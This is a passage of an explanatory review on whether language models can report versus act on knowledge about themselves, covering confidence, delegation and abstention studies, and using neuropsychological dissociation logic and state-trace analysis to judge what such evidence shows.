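# Dissociations between reporting and using self-knowledge in language models

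## What it means for a model to report or use a fact about itself

A language model can state a fact about itself and then act as if the fact were false. It can also act on such a fact but be unable to state it when asked. Psychologists call these mismatches dissociations, because one ability is present without another that normally accompanies it. They matter when people rely on a model's self-knowledge. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure about this dose" needs the model to be more likely to say so when the dose is wrong. A program that lets a model hand difficult cases to a human needs the model to be more likely to hand over the cases it would get wrong, whatever it says about them.

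### Models, and how researchers look inside them

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the program again produces an answer. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a huge collection of text. The finished model's weights are the same for every user. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text, so they differ from question to question.

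Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chatbot, and researchers use it to give a model an unusual behavior to study. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter takes fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones.

Researchers can work directly on a model's activations with probes and steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a piece of information from the activations, such as whether the model's upcoming answer is correct. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to shift the output in a particular way. They typically compute it by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. A successful probe shows that the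 activations contain the information, but only an intervention such as steering shows that changing the activations changes what the model does.

A self-fact is a fact about the model itself, such as what it knows, how it tends to behave or what state it is in. Information about a self-fact can come from four places:

- the prompt, which may name the model or list its earlier answers with marks;
- text about AI in the training data, from which a model can pick up that chatbots invent references (and this may well be true of it);
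- fine-tuning, which changes a model's habits and may leave behind some information about the change;
- the model's current internal state, since the activations behind a firm answer differ from those behind a guess.

How much a correct self-description shows about a model's self-knowledge depends on where the information came from. If it came from the prompt or from public writing about AI, an outsider with access to the same text could describe the model equally well. The model could have an advantage over that outsider when the information comes from its fine-tuning or its current state.

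### Encoded, reported and used

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of work on how models monitor and control their own processing, found little consensus on how to define or assess these abilities. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between encoding, reporting and using a fact. A model encodes a fact about itself if an outside measurement can recover the fact from the model's internal activity. It reports the fact if it states it, in words or as a rating, in answer to a question. It uses the fact if its behaviour depends on the fact and would change appropriately if the fact were different. A read-out is the computation that turns encoded information into an answer or an action, and answers and actions may have different read-outs.

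| Encoded | Reported | Used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A model rates an answer as doubtful and passes the question to an expert |
| yes | no | yes | A model passes on the questions it would fail, but rates its confidence at 90% on all of them |
| yes | yes | no | A model rates an answer as doubtful and gives it anyway, although help is free |
| yes | no | no | A probe can tell that a model is quantised (its weights rounded to save memory), but neither its answers nor its choices depend on this |
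| no | yes | no | A model correctly says that it makes arithmetic slips, because texts about chatbots say so |
| no | no | no | A model that developers fine-tuned to take risks keeps choosing the gamble |

The two combinations with use but no encoding are missing because behaviour cannot depend on a fact that makes no difference inside the model. A probe may still fail to detect that difference.

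Researchers have come closest to measuring whether a model represents, reports and uses a fact about itself in studies of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They computed each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options, and in a separate run asked it to rate its confidence in its answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Both measures of confidence predicted abstention in all four models, and each added predictive information that the other lacked. In one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, they also trained probes on the activations just before the answer. These accounted for 58% of the variance in the probability-based confidence and 39%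 of the variance in the verbal rating. The same activations therefore held information about both measures, and the verbal rating was a partial and rather noisy version of that information.

The activations encoded the model's confidence but little about whether its answer was correct. A probe for correctness scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On hard factual questions, then, a model may have little self-knowledge to use.

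Comparing a model's statements with a probe's results can mislead if the model was trained further in between. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that models' stated confidence before fine-tuning was nearly unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), while a probe on the fine-tuned models reached 0.73. Because both the method of measurement and the models had changed, the comparison cannot show that the models already encoded what the probe found before they were fine-tuned.

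### A habit without knowledge of the habit

People most often misread the last row of the table. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on examples in which the gamble is always the right choice, then offer it a sure $50 or an even chance of $100, and it takes the gamble. The choice is fully explained by the fine-tuning, which raised the probability of the tokens that pick the gamble. The model doesn't need any information that it is risk-seeking. It has a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a thing can have a disposition without knowing it. A man who has lost his sense of smell will walk into a kitchen full of gas whether or not he is aware of the loss. If he is aware of it, he may use that knowledge by buying a gas detector.

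To show that a model uses a fact about itself, a test must look at behaviour other than the behaviour the fact describes. A risk-seeking model that takes a gamble does not meet this requirement, even if it would not have gambled without being risk-seeking, because gambling is what the fact describes. The model would be using the fact if it asked for a lower spending limit before it started trading, and a cautious model given the same instructions did not.

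The test for use is therefore whether some behaviour, other than the one the self-fact describes, varies with the self-fact in the direction that suits the task, and whether this variation cannot be explained by the input alone. The second condition excludes cases such as a model that sends every question full of long chemical names to an expert. The model will seem to know what it doesn't know, because such questions are hard for nearly everyone, but a rule about chemical names contains no information about the model.

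Behaviour can also follow a sentence about the self while ignoring the fact. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, worked with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and which in this case could either answer alone or call a tool for help. At the end of the working they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let the model carry on. Across nine open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) and two question sets, the median difference in tool use between the two sentences was 20.6 percentage points. That is a strong effect for one sentence. Yet only 42% of the changes in behaviour went the right way, towards the tool on questions the model fails alone or away from it on questions it can manage. Random changes in the same number would have done about 2 points worse. The models responded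 to a statement of doubt and barely checked it against anything. (A model that obeyed the sentence every time would score no better than random by construction, so low targeting alone does not show that a model lacks self-knowledge. It shows that the self-knowledge, if there is any, seldom overrules the sentence.)

### The Delegate Game

A cleaner test checks whether the model acts on its own uncertainty. Animals cannot fill in a rating scale, so psychologists usually let them decline a trial and check whether they decline the ones they would have failed. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method as the Delegate Game, partly because he distrusted self-reports. Models learn from much of what people have written, including introspective prose, so a convincing self-description may just repeat what someone else wrote.

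Before the game, a baseline test measured which questions each of 17 models got right on its own. The models answered 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, a benchmark that requires reasoning, and 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the science set and a multiple-choice version of the factual set, so that question type and answer format could vary separately.

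In the game that follows, the prompt contains a constructed record of 50 earlier questions, with marks that show how good the model's teammate is. The model then receives new questions one at a time and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. It is instructed to maximise the number of questions the team gets right, and is not asked for a confidence rating. A model that can tell which questions it would fail should pass those to the teammate and answer the rest.

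The number of correct answers the team gives is a poor measure of this. An earlier write-up of the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, used it and found that eight of 11 models gained accuracy by delegating on the science questions, but only two did on the factual ones. Much of the difference came from general habits: some models delegate nearly every question and others hardly any, and either habit can hide a good sense of which questions are hard.

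The main score is instead a partial correlation. Let D be the decision on a question (1 for answering, 0 for delegating), let C be the baseline result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and let Z be a list of surface features of the question: its topic, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science set, how difficult human raters found it. For some models Z also includes the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. The calculation predicts D from Z and C from Z, keeps the two sets of prediction errors, and correlates them:

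r = corr(D − D̂(Z), C − Ĉ(Z))

A score of 0 means that, after controlling for the surface features, the decision has no linear relation to whether the model can answer the question. A perfect match would score 1.

The highest score for any model on any question set was 0.3. Many models scored significantly above zero, but few did so on all four sets, and newer models tended to do better. Part of the weakness lies in the yardstick, because C is crude: a model can be right by luck or wrong with good reason for confidence. So Ackerman ran a second version for the models that return token probabilities, and replaced C with the entropy of the baseline answer,

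H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one option and highest when the options are level. Against this measure of the model's own uncertainty, the best correlation rose to nearly 0.5.

Several things lowered the scores. Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and nearly 30% of the features that mattered were linked to delegation in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more on questions with a numeric answer, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models tended to answer questions themselves regardless of the teammate's record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher than the stronger of the two players would have alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

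This counts as use, though the correlation is weak. The self-fact is that the model would get this question wrong, and the behaviour is delegating the question. Delegating is different from answering wrongly, so the two are not correlated by definition, whereas risk-seeking and gambling are. The correlation also runs in the direction that suits the task, with the model delegating more often on questions it would get wrong. Within a game, the weights and the teammate's record stay the same, while the decision varies from question to question with the model's own earlier results.

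When a model can either name an answer option or delegate the question, it might delegate without assessing anything, just because no option's token is more probable than the "delegate" token. To rule this out, Ackerman had some of the models first decide whether to delegate, and showed them the question again for an answer only if they kept it. The effect was smaller but generally persisted.

The game also allows a comparison between report and use. Ackerman asked the same models to rate their confidence directly. Compared with the delegation decisions, the ratings followed the surface features more closely and, in most cases, the baseline entropy less closely. The ratings and decisions seem to draw on the same information but weight it differently. They must share some of it, at least after training, because *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports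 that training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, only on answer-or-delegate choices also improved its stated confidence.

A model can use a fact about itself and still make a bad decision. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models the option of consulting an expert for a score penalty. As in the Delegate Game, all seven asked more often when their confidence was low. At the highest penalty, even a correct answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer of the model's own scored 0. The models should therefore never have asked at that penalty, but they did on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

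### Could the question alone explain it?

In May 2026 two papers argued that much apparent self-access in language models is nothing of the kind. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which a model sees example sentences with labels derived from its own activations, and then has to label new sentences. Success had passed for evidence that models monitor their internal states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, taking the representation of the words before the model has done any processing of them. On labels from the main directions of variation in the activations, these classifiers generally matched or beat the model. For another kind of label, which came from a probe for whether a sentence describes something unethical, the model could succeed just by judging the ethics. When they scrambled the ethical labels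 before training the probe, so that the direction it found no longer meant anything, the models' accuracy fell close to what always guessing the commoner label would achieve. (The scrambling is a harsh control. An arbitrary direction may be hard to infer from examples even for a system with some access to it, so the input-only classifiers are the stronger half of the case.)

They found a similar weakness in experiments where a model has to detect that researchers have added a steering vector to its activations. Llama-3.1-70B could do this, but it also reported tampering with its activations when the researchers had only written in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. When it had to choose between tampering, a manipulated prompt and no intervention, it performed near chance. It may have detected only that something was odd.

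From this they draw a condition for what they call privileged access. Let t be the text, h(t) the activations it produces and y(t) the label. Write I(a; b) for mutual information, the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Then I(t; y(t)) should be low and I(h(t); y(t)) high, meaning that the label should be predictable from the activations but not from the text. This condition makes sense for an observer who has the text but not the weights. No single model could meet it literally, because with fixed weights the text determines the activations and the activations determine the label, so the text contains everything needed to work out the label. The test for use should treat "the input alone" the same way, as a matter of how well someone could predict the behaviour from the text without knowing which model received it.

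The Delegate Game does only moderately well by this standard. Ackerman included the list Z to meet the objection, but Z is a short list of features chosen in advance. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers the whole input, and a classifier given the whole question might find cues to difficulty that a list of topics and lengths would miss. Entropy does not solve the problem either, because a question that is hard for everyone will tend to leave any given model uncertain.

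The second of the May papers, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026), shows how serious this could be. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then compared the replies with the results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The average opinion of all the models generally predicted a given model's success better than that model's own opinion did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the average opinion scored 0.750 and the model's own opinion scored 0.622, where 0.5 is guessing. When two models had similar overall accuracy but only one said it could answer a question, that difference barely helped predict which would succeed. The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where some models were quietly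 solving the problem before replying.

These were yes-or-no reports, which don't record degrees of confidence. Ackerman's comparison suggests that a model's decisions to delegate track its uncertainty more closely than its ratings do, so the result may not apply to those decisions. The result does show what the input can explain when an experiment relies on models' reports about themselves.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the abstention experiments, which had stricter controls. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o itself answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. They also controlled for how easily a search could find relevant text and for the question's meaning, summarised in ten numbers. Confidence still had roughly ten times the effect of any of these on whether the model abstained. They also steered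 Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on 66.5% of questions when they added a vector for low confidence and 7.0% when they added its opposite. The questions were the same in both cases, so their properties can't explain the difference. However, the vector came from trials that differed both in how probable the best answer was and in how probable abstention was, so part of its effect may come from directly changing the probability of the "abstain" option rather than from changing confidence.

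Singh and colleagues would not call any of this introspection, even with the input fully controlled. On their account, introspection requires a second process that has the first as its object, and behaviour alone can never establish that such a process exists. Using a fact about itself requires less of a model. Its decision only has to depend on how firmly this particular model holds this particular answer, whatever mechanism produces that decision.

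On the present evidence, delegation very probably depends on something in the model's processing of the question, but whether that something is particular to the model is an open question. Applying Moran and Whiting's method to decisions instead of statements would help settle it. Two models with the same overall accuracy that fail on different questions would both play the Delegate Game, and researchers would check whether each model delegates the questions it gets wrong more often than the questions the other gets wrong. Ackerman's analysis does not include that comparison.

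## Single and double dissociations in neuropsychology

In the Delegate Game, the same models' ratings and decisions followed somewhat different cues. A gap between two scores may mean that the answer and the action have separate read-outs, or that they share one read-out and one of the tasks is harder. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have worked on distinguishing these two explanations since the 1950s. Their reasoning is about scores and conditions, so it applies to language models as well as to patients.

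### Teuber's second lesion

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber encountered the problem while studying wounded servicemen. In 1945 he and the neurologist Morris Bender began testing men with fresh battle injuries in an improvised laboratory at the San Diego Naval Hospital. After the war, at New York University, he drew up lists of veterans with penetrating head wounds and tested their touch, hearing and vision. He selected them for their head injuries, whether or not they reported symptoms. To tell which scores were abnormally low, he compared them with a large group of veterans whose wounds had damaged only nerves outside the brain. Such control groups were not yet standard in testing human patients, as Hurvich, Jameson and Rosenblith (1987) point out in *Hans-Lukas Teuber*.

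Damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell visual patterns apart, a finding Teuber discussed in a 1955 review. Suppose a patient with this damage can still tell objects apart by touch. The temporal lobes might serve vision and not touch, but telling things apart by sight might also just be more vulnerable to the damage, as Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation*, a philosopher's study of the method. Karl Lashley had found something similar in rats. Lesions in any part of the cortex seriously disturbed their ability to run a complex maze if they destroyed more than 15% of it, while the ability to run a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50%. This difference is not a good reason to infer that rats have a special system for complex mazes.

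Teuber therefore asked for a second lesion, in another place, that impaired touch and spared vision. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

### The definitions, and two memory patients

In a single dissociation, a patient scores below the normal range on task A but within it on task B. A double dissociation adds a second patient who scores within the normal range on A but below it on B. Teuber also required the two patients to have lesions in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this requirement because they use patients to identify the components of the mind and care less about where in the brain they are. Researchers can also compare two conditions instead of two patients, such as two doses of a drug or two versions of a language model.

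Memory research shows how much the second patient adds. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could still repeat back six digits, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, that everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory. On that theory, long-term memory requires everything short-term memory does plus some further process, and H.M. had lost only the further process.

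On that theory, the reverse case could not exist. Then Elizabeth Warrington met K.F., whose left parietal lobe had been damaged by a head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new word pairs normally. Her colleague Tim Shallice told her that this was "theoretically impossible". As Davies recounts, K.F.'s case shifted support towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store that digit tests measure, a shift that H.M.'s case alone could not have produced.

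### Acting without reporting

The best-known patients who act on information they cannot report have impaired vision. One of them, D.B., had much of the visual cortex on the right side of his brain surgically removed, and he said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his field of view. In the early 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed lights in the blind region and asked him to point to where they had been. He insisted that he was guessing, but he pointed close to the right places, and he could also tell lines of different orientations apart. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight. D.B. was surprised to learn how well he had done, so he had been wrong about his own performance as well as about the lights.

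D.F. lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues gave her a card and showed her a slot that they could set to any angle. When they asked her to show the slot's angle by turning the card in her hand, without reaching out, her answers were close to random. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the right angle as she reached. Both tasks used the same hand and the same card, so a problem with speech doesn't explain the difference. Information about the angle guided her reaching but was not available for her judgement.

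People with amnesia can learn things without knowing that they have learned them. Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer and fewer errors, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. Like the risk-seeking model's gambles, his improvement shows a changed habit rather than use of the fact that he had practised. In an older anecdote, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his palm and pricked an amnesic woman as they shook hands. Later she would not take his hand, though she could not remember the pinprick. Her refusal comes closer to use, because it suited what had happened and was a different behaviour from the one he had provoked with the pin.

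### Stating without acting

Patients with frontal lobe damage can often repeat a rule that they are failing to follow. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described patients who could repeat an instruction to squeeze a rubber bulb at a signal but did not squeeze it when the signal came. In a 1996 experiment, John Duncan and colleagues showed people letters and digits in quick succession on the left and right of a screen and asked them to read out only the letters on one side. Late in each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to read from next. Many frontal patients did not act on the sign, although they could explain afterwards what it meant. Duncan called this goal neglect. He also found it in healthy people who did poorly on a reasoning test, so it can occur without a brain lesion.

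A gambling task gave a similar result with knowledge that the patients worked out themselves. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Three of their six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes eventually said correctly which decks were bad, but kept drawing from those decks.

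People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the upper part of the parietal lobe, show nearly the reverse of D.F.'s pattern. They can see and describe how a slot is tilted, which D.F. could not judge, but they hold their hand at the wrong angle when they reach for it. In Duncan's experiment, no group showed the reverse of goal neglect. Explaining a rule at leisure is easier than applying it during a fast task, so the frontal patients may have failed only the harder of two tests.

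### Anosognosia

Most of these patients fail to report or act on a fact about the world, such as where a light was, how a slot is tilted or what a plus sign means, whereas patients with anosognosia fail to report a fact about themselves. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the term in 1914 for patients who were paralysed on one side and did not seem to know it. The typical patient has had a stroke in the right half of the brain and cannot move the left arm. If asked whether the arm works, the patient says it does. If asked to lift it, the patient may claim to have done so, or explain that the arm is tired today. These patients are not necessarily lying or generally confused, since some are sensible about everything else, including their other impairments.

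Neither a patient's denial of paralysis nor the stillness of the arm shows whether the information is missing or only unavailable for report, so a test has to look at other behaviour. For example, someone who knows that one arm is useless will lift a loaded tray with the good hand under the middle, while someone who doesn't know will grip one edge and tip the tray. In 2010, Gianna Cocchini and colleagues gave patients two-handed tasks like this, and some of those who denied their paralysis approached them as a one-handed person would. These patients used a fact about themselves that they did not report, which is why one study of language models uses anosognosia as an analogy.

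### How one ability can look like two

Suppose that report and use both depend on a single quantity p, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how good the model's information about itself is. The report task is forgiving and the use task is demanding:

report = p^(1/4)

use = p³

The cube is plausible because a task has exactly this score if it requires three independent steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. Handing a question to a teammate could be such a task, since the model has to detect its own uncertainty, compare itself with the teammate, and choose based on that comparison.

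Suppose damage to the information lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5. Report then falls from 0.97 to 0.84, and use from 0.73 to 0.13. With 30 questions in each condition, the expected number of correct reports would fall from about 29 to 25, which is not a statistically significant difference (Fisher's exact test, p-value 0.19). Correct uses would fall from about 22 to about 4, which is clearly significant. A researcher would conclude that the damage abolished use and spared report, and would probably propose two systems, although the example was constructed with only one. If the exponents were swapped, the same damage would lead to the opposite conclusion.

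Shallice called this a resource artefact, though "difficulty artefact" is a plainer name. His example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. No one would conclude from this that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. In *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, Damasceno (2010) likewise warns clinicians that a patient may pass one task and fail the other simply because the first demands less.

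A second patient does not necessarily solve this problem. A single ability p could still underlie both tasks, with the use score equal to p and the report score following a steep S-shaped curve, p⁸/(p⁸ + 0.5⁸), which stays high under mild damage and then drops sharply. A mildly damaged patient with p = 0.8 would score 0.98 on report and 0.80 on use, while a severely damaged patient with p = 0.3 would score 0.02 on report and 0.30 on use. The first patient does better on report than on use and the second does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation. But the second patient does worse than the first on both tasks, and one ability with two levels of damage explains all four scores.

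Avoiding the artefact requires comparing the two patients with each other on each task, rather than comparing each patient's own scores across tasks. Davies, following Shallice, explains that patient A must do significantly better than patient B on one task, and patient B significantly better than patient A on the other, a pattern called a crossover. Each patient can score in the normal range on their better task without producing a crossover, because both patients can be in the normal range on a task while one scores well above the other.

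*Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150*, a review of research on how the brain handles language, describes thirty patients with damage to a bundle of fibres that connects language areas in the left half of the brain. Two of them showed opposite patterns. One named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of spoken words, while the other named 28% of the pictures and repeated every word. Scores on the two tasks were positively correlated across the whole group (0.73), so the group results alone would have hidden these opposite patterns.

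### Why a crossover rules out a single quantity

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) turns the argument against a single ability into a proof. The paper deals with perception without awareness, where researchers compare a direct measure, such as asking people what they saw, with an indirect one, such as the effect of an unseen picture on how fast people respond. In this sense, a language model's reports of its self-knowledge are a direct measure, and its use of that knowledge is an indirect one.

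Their definitions compare two conditions and do not mention a normal range. Two scores form a single dissociation if one changes clearly between the conditions and the other stays the same. They form a double dissociation if one clearly rises and the other clearly falls, which is the crossover when the conditions are two patients.

The proof has four premises:

- Report and use each depend on one quantity p and on nothing else that differs between the conditions, so report = f(p) and use = g(p).
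- Neither score ever falls when p rises. It may rise or stay level.
- On both scales, a higher number means better performance.
- The observed changes are real and not noise.

Suppose report is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1, so f(p₂) > f(p₁). Then p₂ must be greater than p₁, because otherwise the second premise would imply f(p₂) ≤ f(p₁). Suppose also that use is lower in condition 2, so g(p₂) < g(p₁). By the same reasoning, p₂ must be less than p₁. Since p₂ cannot be both greater and less than p₁, at least one premise is false. If the scales and statistics are sound and more information never lowers report or use, then report and use do not both depend on p alone.

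In an invented example, a model states whether it will answer each of 200 questions correctly, and 60% of its statements are right. In a separate run, it either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and 80% of its choices are suitable. After fine-tuning, its statements on 200 new questions are right 75% of the time, but only 65% of its choices are suitable. Both changes exceed three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. A change in the model's information about itself can't explain both either, because that information would have to improve to make the statements more accurate and worsen to make the choices less suitable. Something else must also have changed, though it could simply be that the model became more reluctant to pass questions on.

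If use had stayed at 80%, we could conclude nothing, because use might have reached its ceiling or the improvement in p might have been too small to raise it. If use had fallen while report stayed at 60%, a difficulty artefact could explain that too.

The proof doesn't require report and use to be on the same scale. It depends only on which of two numbers is larger, and stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change that. Researchers who want to argue from one score's being higher than the other do need a common scale. They also have to assume that the direct measure is at least as sensitive as the indirect one, as Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024) explain in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*. They recommend plotting the indirect measure against the direct one, with a point for each condition. Single dissociations then lie along a vertical or a horizontal line, and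 a double dissociation appears wherever the line between two points slopes downward. A single quantity that helps both scores can produce any path through the plot except a downward one. (With three or more conditions, a pattern called reversed association can count against a single quantity under still weaker assumptions.)

Healthy people also produce such downward slopes. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) describes experiments in which viewers pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed. Another arrow, the prime, flashed up just before it. Viewers responded faster when the two arrows pointed the same way and slower when they did not. The later arrow also masked the prime, making it hard to see. In one experiment, viewers could not tell which way the prime had pointed, over more than 3,000 trials each, yet it still affected their speed, which is a single dissociation.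 In some conditions of another experiment, a longer delay between the arrows at first made the prime harder to identify, while its effect on speed kept growing. Over that range of delays the two measures moved in opposite directions, which is a double dissociation and does not require showing that viewers saw nothing of the prime.

### What a single dissociation has to assume

The first of those experiments is still the more common kind, and it can count as evidence if researchers make further assumptions. Schmidt sets these out using c for the information that a person can report and u for the information that affects behaviour but that the person cannot report. Neither can be negative. The direct measure D and the indirect measure I may each depend on both c and u, and neither measure falls when c or u rises. The experiment finds that D is zero and I is above zero, and the researcher wants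 to conclude that u is above zero.

Since I is above zero, at least one of c and u must be. If c were zero, the effect would have to come from u. But D = 0 does not show that c is zero, because D may not respond to a small amount of c. Schmidt compares D to an old barometer whose needle never moves the wrong way but can stick while the pressure changes, until someone taps the glass. To infer c = 0 from D = 0, the researcher has to assume that D registers every change in c, however small, and random error alone is enough to break that assumption. Alternatively, the researcher can assume that I responds only to u, which makes D unnecessary. That assumption is hard to defend when the question is whether the behaviour draws on reportable information.

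Language models' confidence ratings often vary little from answer to answer. If a model rates nearly every answer at 90% but still delegates sensibly, its choices may depend on information that it could have reported on a finer scale or in answer to a more pointed question. A double dissociation can be shown even when ratings vary this little, because report only has to change clearly in one direction between two conditions.

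Schmidt and Biafora require that the direct measure, besides being sensitive, target the same feature that drives the indirect effect. Schmidt's example of a mismatch is a well-known experiment in which people decided whether a number was larger or smaller than five, and a hidden number just before it sped them up or slowed them down. The experimenters tested awareness of the hidden number by asking people to detect it or to tell it from random letters. They did not ask whether it was larger or smaller than five, which was the information that had affected people's speed. The same mistake is easy to make with the Delegate Game. The decision to hand a question to the teammate depends on whether the teammate is more likely to get it right, so the matching direct question is "Which of you is more likely to get this right?" rather than a general confidence rating, which leaves out the teammate.

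Schmidt and Biafora find the same fault in one of Schmidt's earlier studies, which used a visual illusion that makes one grey surface look lighter than another. People's judgements of lightness followed the illusion, while the speed of their responses followed the contrast between each patch and its immediate background. Schmidt and his colleagues had taken this as a split between conscious perception and unconscious processing. But anyone can see whether a grey patch is lighter or darker than its background. If the experimenters had asked about that, the answers would have been highly accurate and would have agreed with the response times. People could report the contrast that guided their responses, but the experimenters had asked them about lightness instead.

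## What a double dissociation can and cannot prove

A crossover between two conditions shows that report and use do not both depend on a single quantity that improves both. Psychologists have usually wanted to draw a stronger conclusion, that separate systems carry out the two tasks. This conclusion requires three further premises: no single process helps one task while hurting the other, damage to a single mechanism does not by itself produce opposite patterns, and the two cases are not just the oddest pair in a large collection. Critics have challenged all three, with some success.

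### One process that helps one task and hurts the other

A double dissociation does not by itself prove that two abilities depend on separate systems, because a tradeoff can produce the same pattern. For example, typists who slow down make fewer mistakes but finish fewer pages. A slow typist would therefore beat a fast one on accuracy and lose on output, even if typists have no separate systems for the two.

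Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can mimic a double dissociation as well as a single one. Their remedy is to look for a reversed association, a pattern in which two scores rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. The two comparisons can share a condition, so three conditions are enough. Suppose three variants of a language model have these scores, written as (report, use):

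- variant A: (0.5, 0.5)
- variant B: (0.7, 0.7)
- variant C: (0.9, 0.4)

A process that helps report and hurts use would explain the crossover between variants B and C, but not why both scores rise from A to B. More generally, suppose both scores depend only on a quantity p, and each score either only rises or only falls as p rises. Report rises from A to B and again from B to C, so p must move in the same direction at both steps. Use would then also have to move in one direction, but it goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.4, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

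The argument no longer requires p to help both tasks, but it still requires p's effect on each task to keep the same direction. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, give an example where the direction changes. A well-known model of how people sort objects into categories includes a number for the share of attention that goes to one of two features. As that share grows, performance keeps improving on a task where only that feature matters, but on a task where both features matter equally, it improves up to an even split and then gets worse. Increasing this one number can therefore raise both scores or raise one and lower the other.

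A language model's doubt could work the same way. The more the model doubts its answers, the more of its errors it will flag when asked. Its decisions about when to hand questions to a teammate will improve only up to a point, after which it will start giving away questions it would have got right.

A reversed association also reveals less about the two processes, if there are two, than Dunn and Kirsner thought. They held that the processes had to vary independently, but Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in *Beyond Existence*. Let one score be p₁ + p₂, and let p₂ = −p₁², so that the second process shrinks as the first grows. The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the other score rises with p₁ throughout, the result is a reversed association, even though p₁ completely determines p₂.

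### Counting parameters is not counting systems

In 1979 Bamber turned the plot of one score against another into a formal method, state-trace analysis. It estimates how many parameters vary across the conditions. If only one varies, the points lie on a single curve, which may bend back down because increasing a parameter need not always raise the scores. If two or more vary, the points can spread over an area or fall on separate curves. The method requires that small changes in the parameter cause small changes in the scores, and that different values of the parameter never give the same pair of scores.

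Variants A, B and C could all lie on one bent curve, so three points aren't enough to determine how many parameters vary. A researcher would need many more conditions, close enough together to show whether the results fall along a single curve. A third score would also let them tell two varying parameters from three or more.

Even a clear answer would not give the number of systems. To show why, Ashby and Bamber imagine firing a cannon repeatedly, varying the angle of the barrel, the amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball. They record how high the ball goes, how long it flies and how far away it lands. Two parameters, the ball's horizontal and vertical speed as it leaves the barrel, are enough to predict all three measurements. One observer could reasonably call the flight a single process, because Newton's laws explain all of it. Another could count two processes, one that sets the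 speed and one that sets the direction. A third could also count two, but divide the flight into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it doesn't.

They also prove the point more formally. They call a model single-system if any parameter change that affects one task also affects the other, and multiple-system if it combines parts that can change separately. For any plot from one kind of model, some model of the other kind can produce exactly the same plot, provided that the plot has no perfectly horizontal or vertical stretches. Such stretches are hard to establish from noisy data, because a nearly horizontal or vertical stretch looks the same as a perfect one. In a simulation study, *State-trace analysis* (2014), changing the learning rate of one small network produced plots with several curves, which researchers usually take as evidence of more than one process.

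A downward slope between two language models, or scattered points from 50 of them, would therefore show that the models differ in more than one quantity that helps performance, but not that any of them has separate read-outs for report and use.

### Damaging a network on purpose

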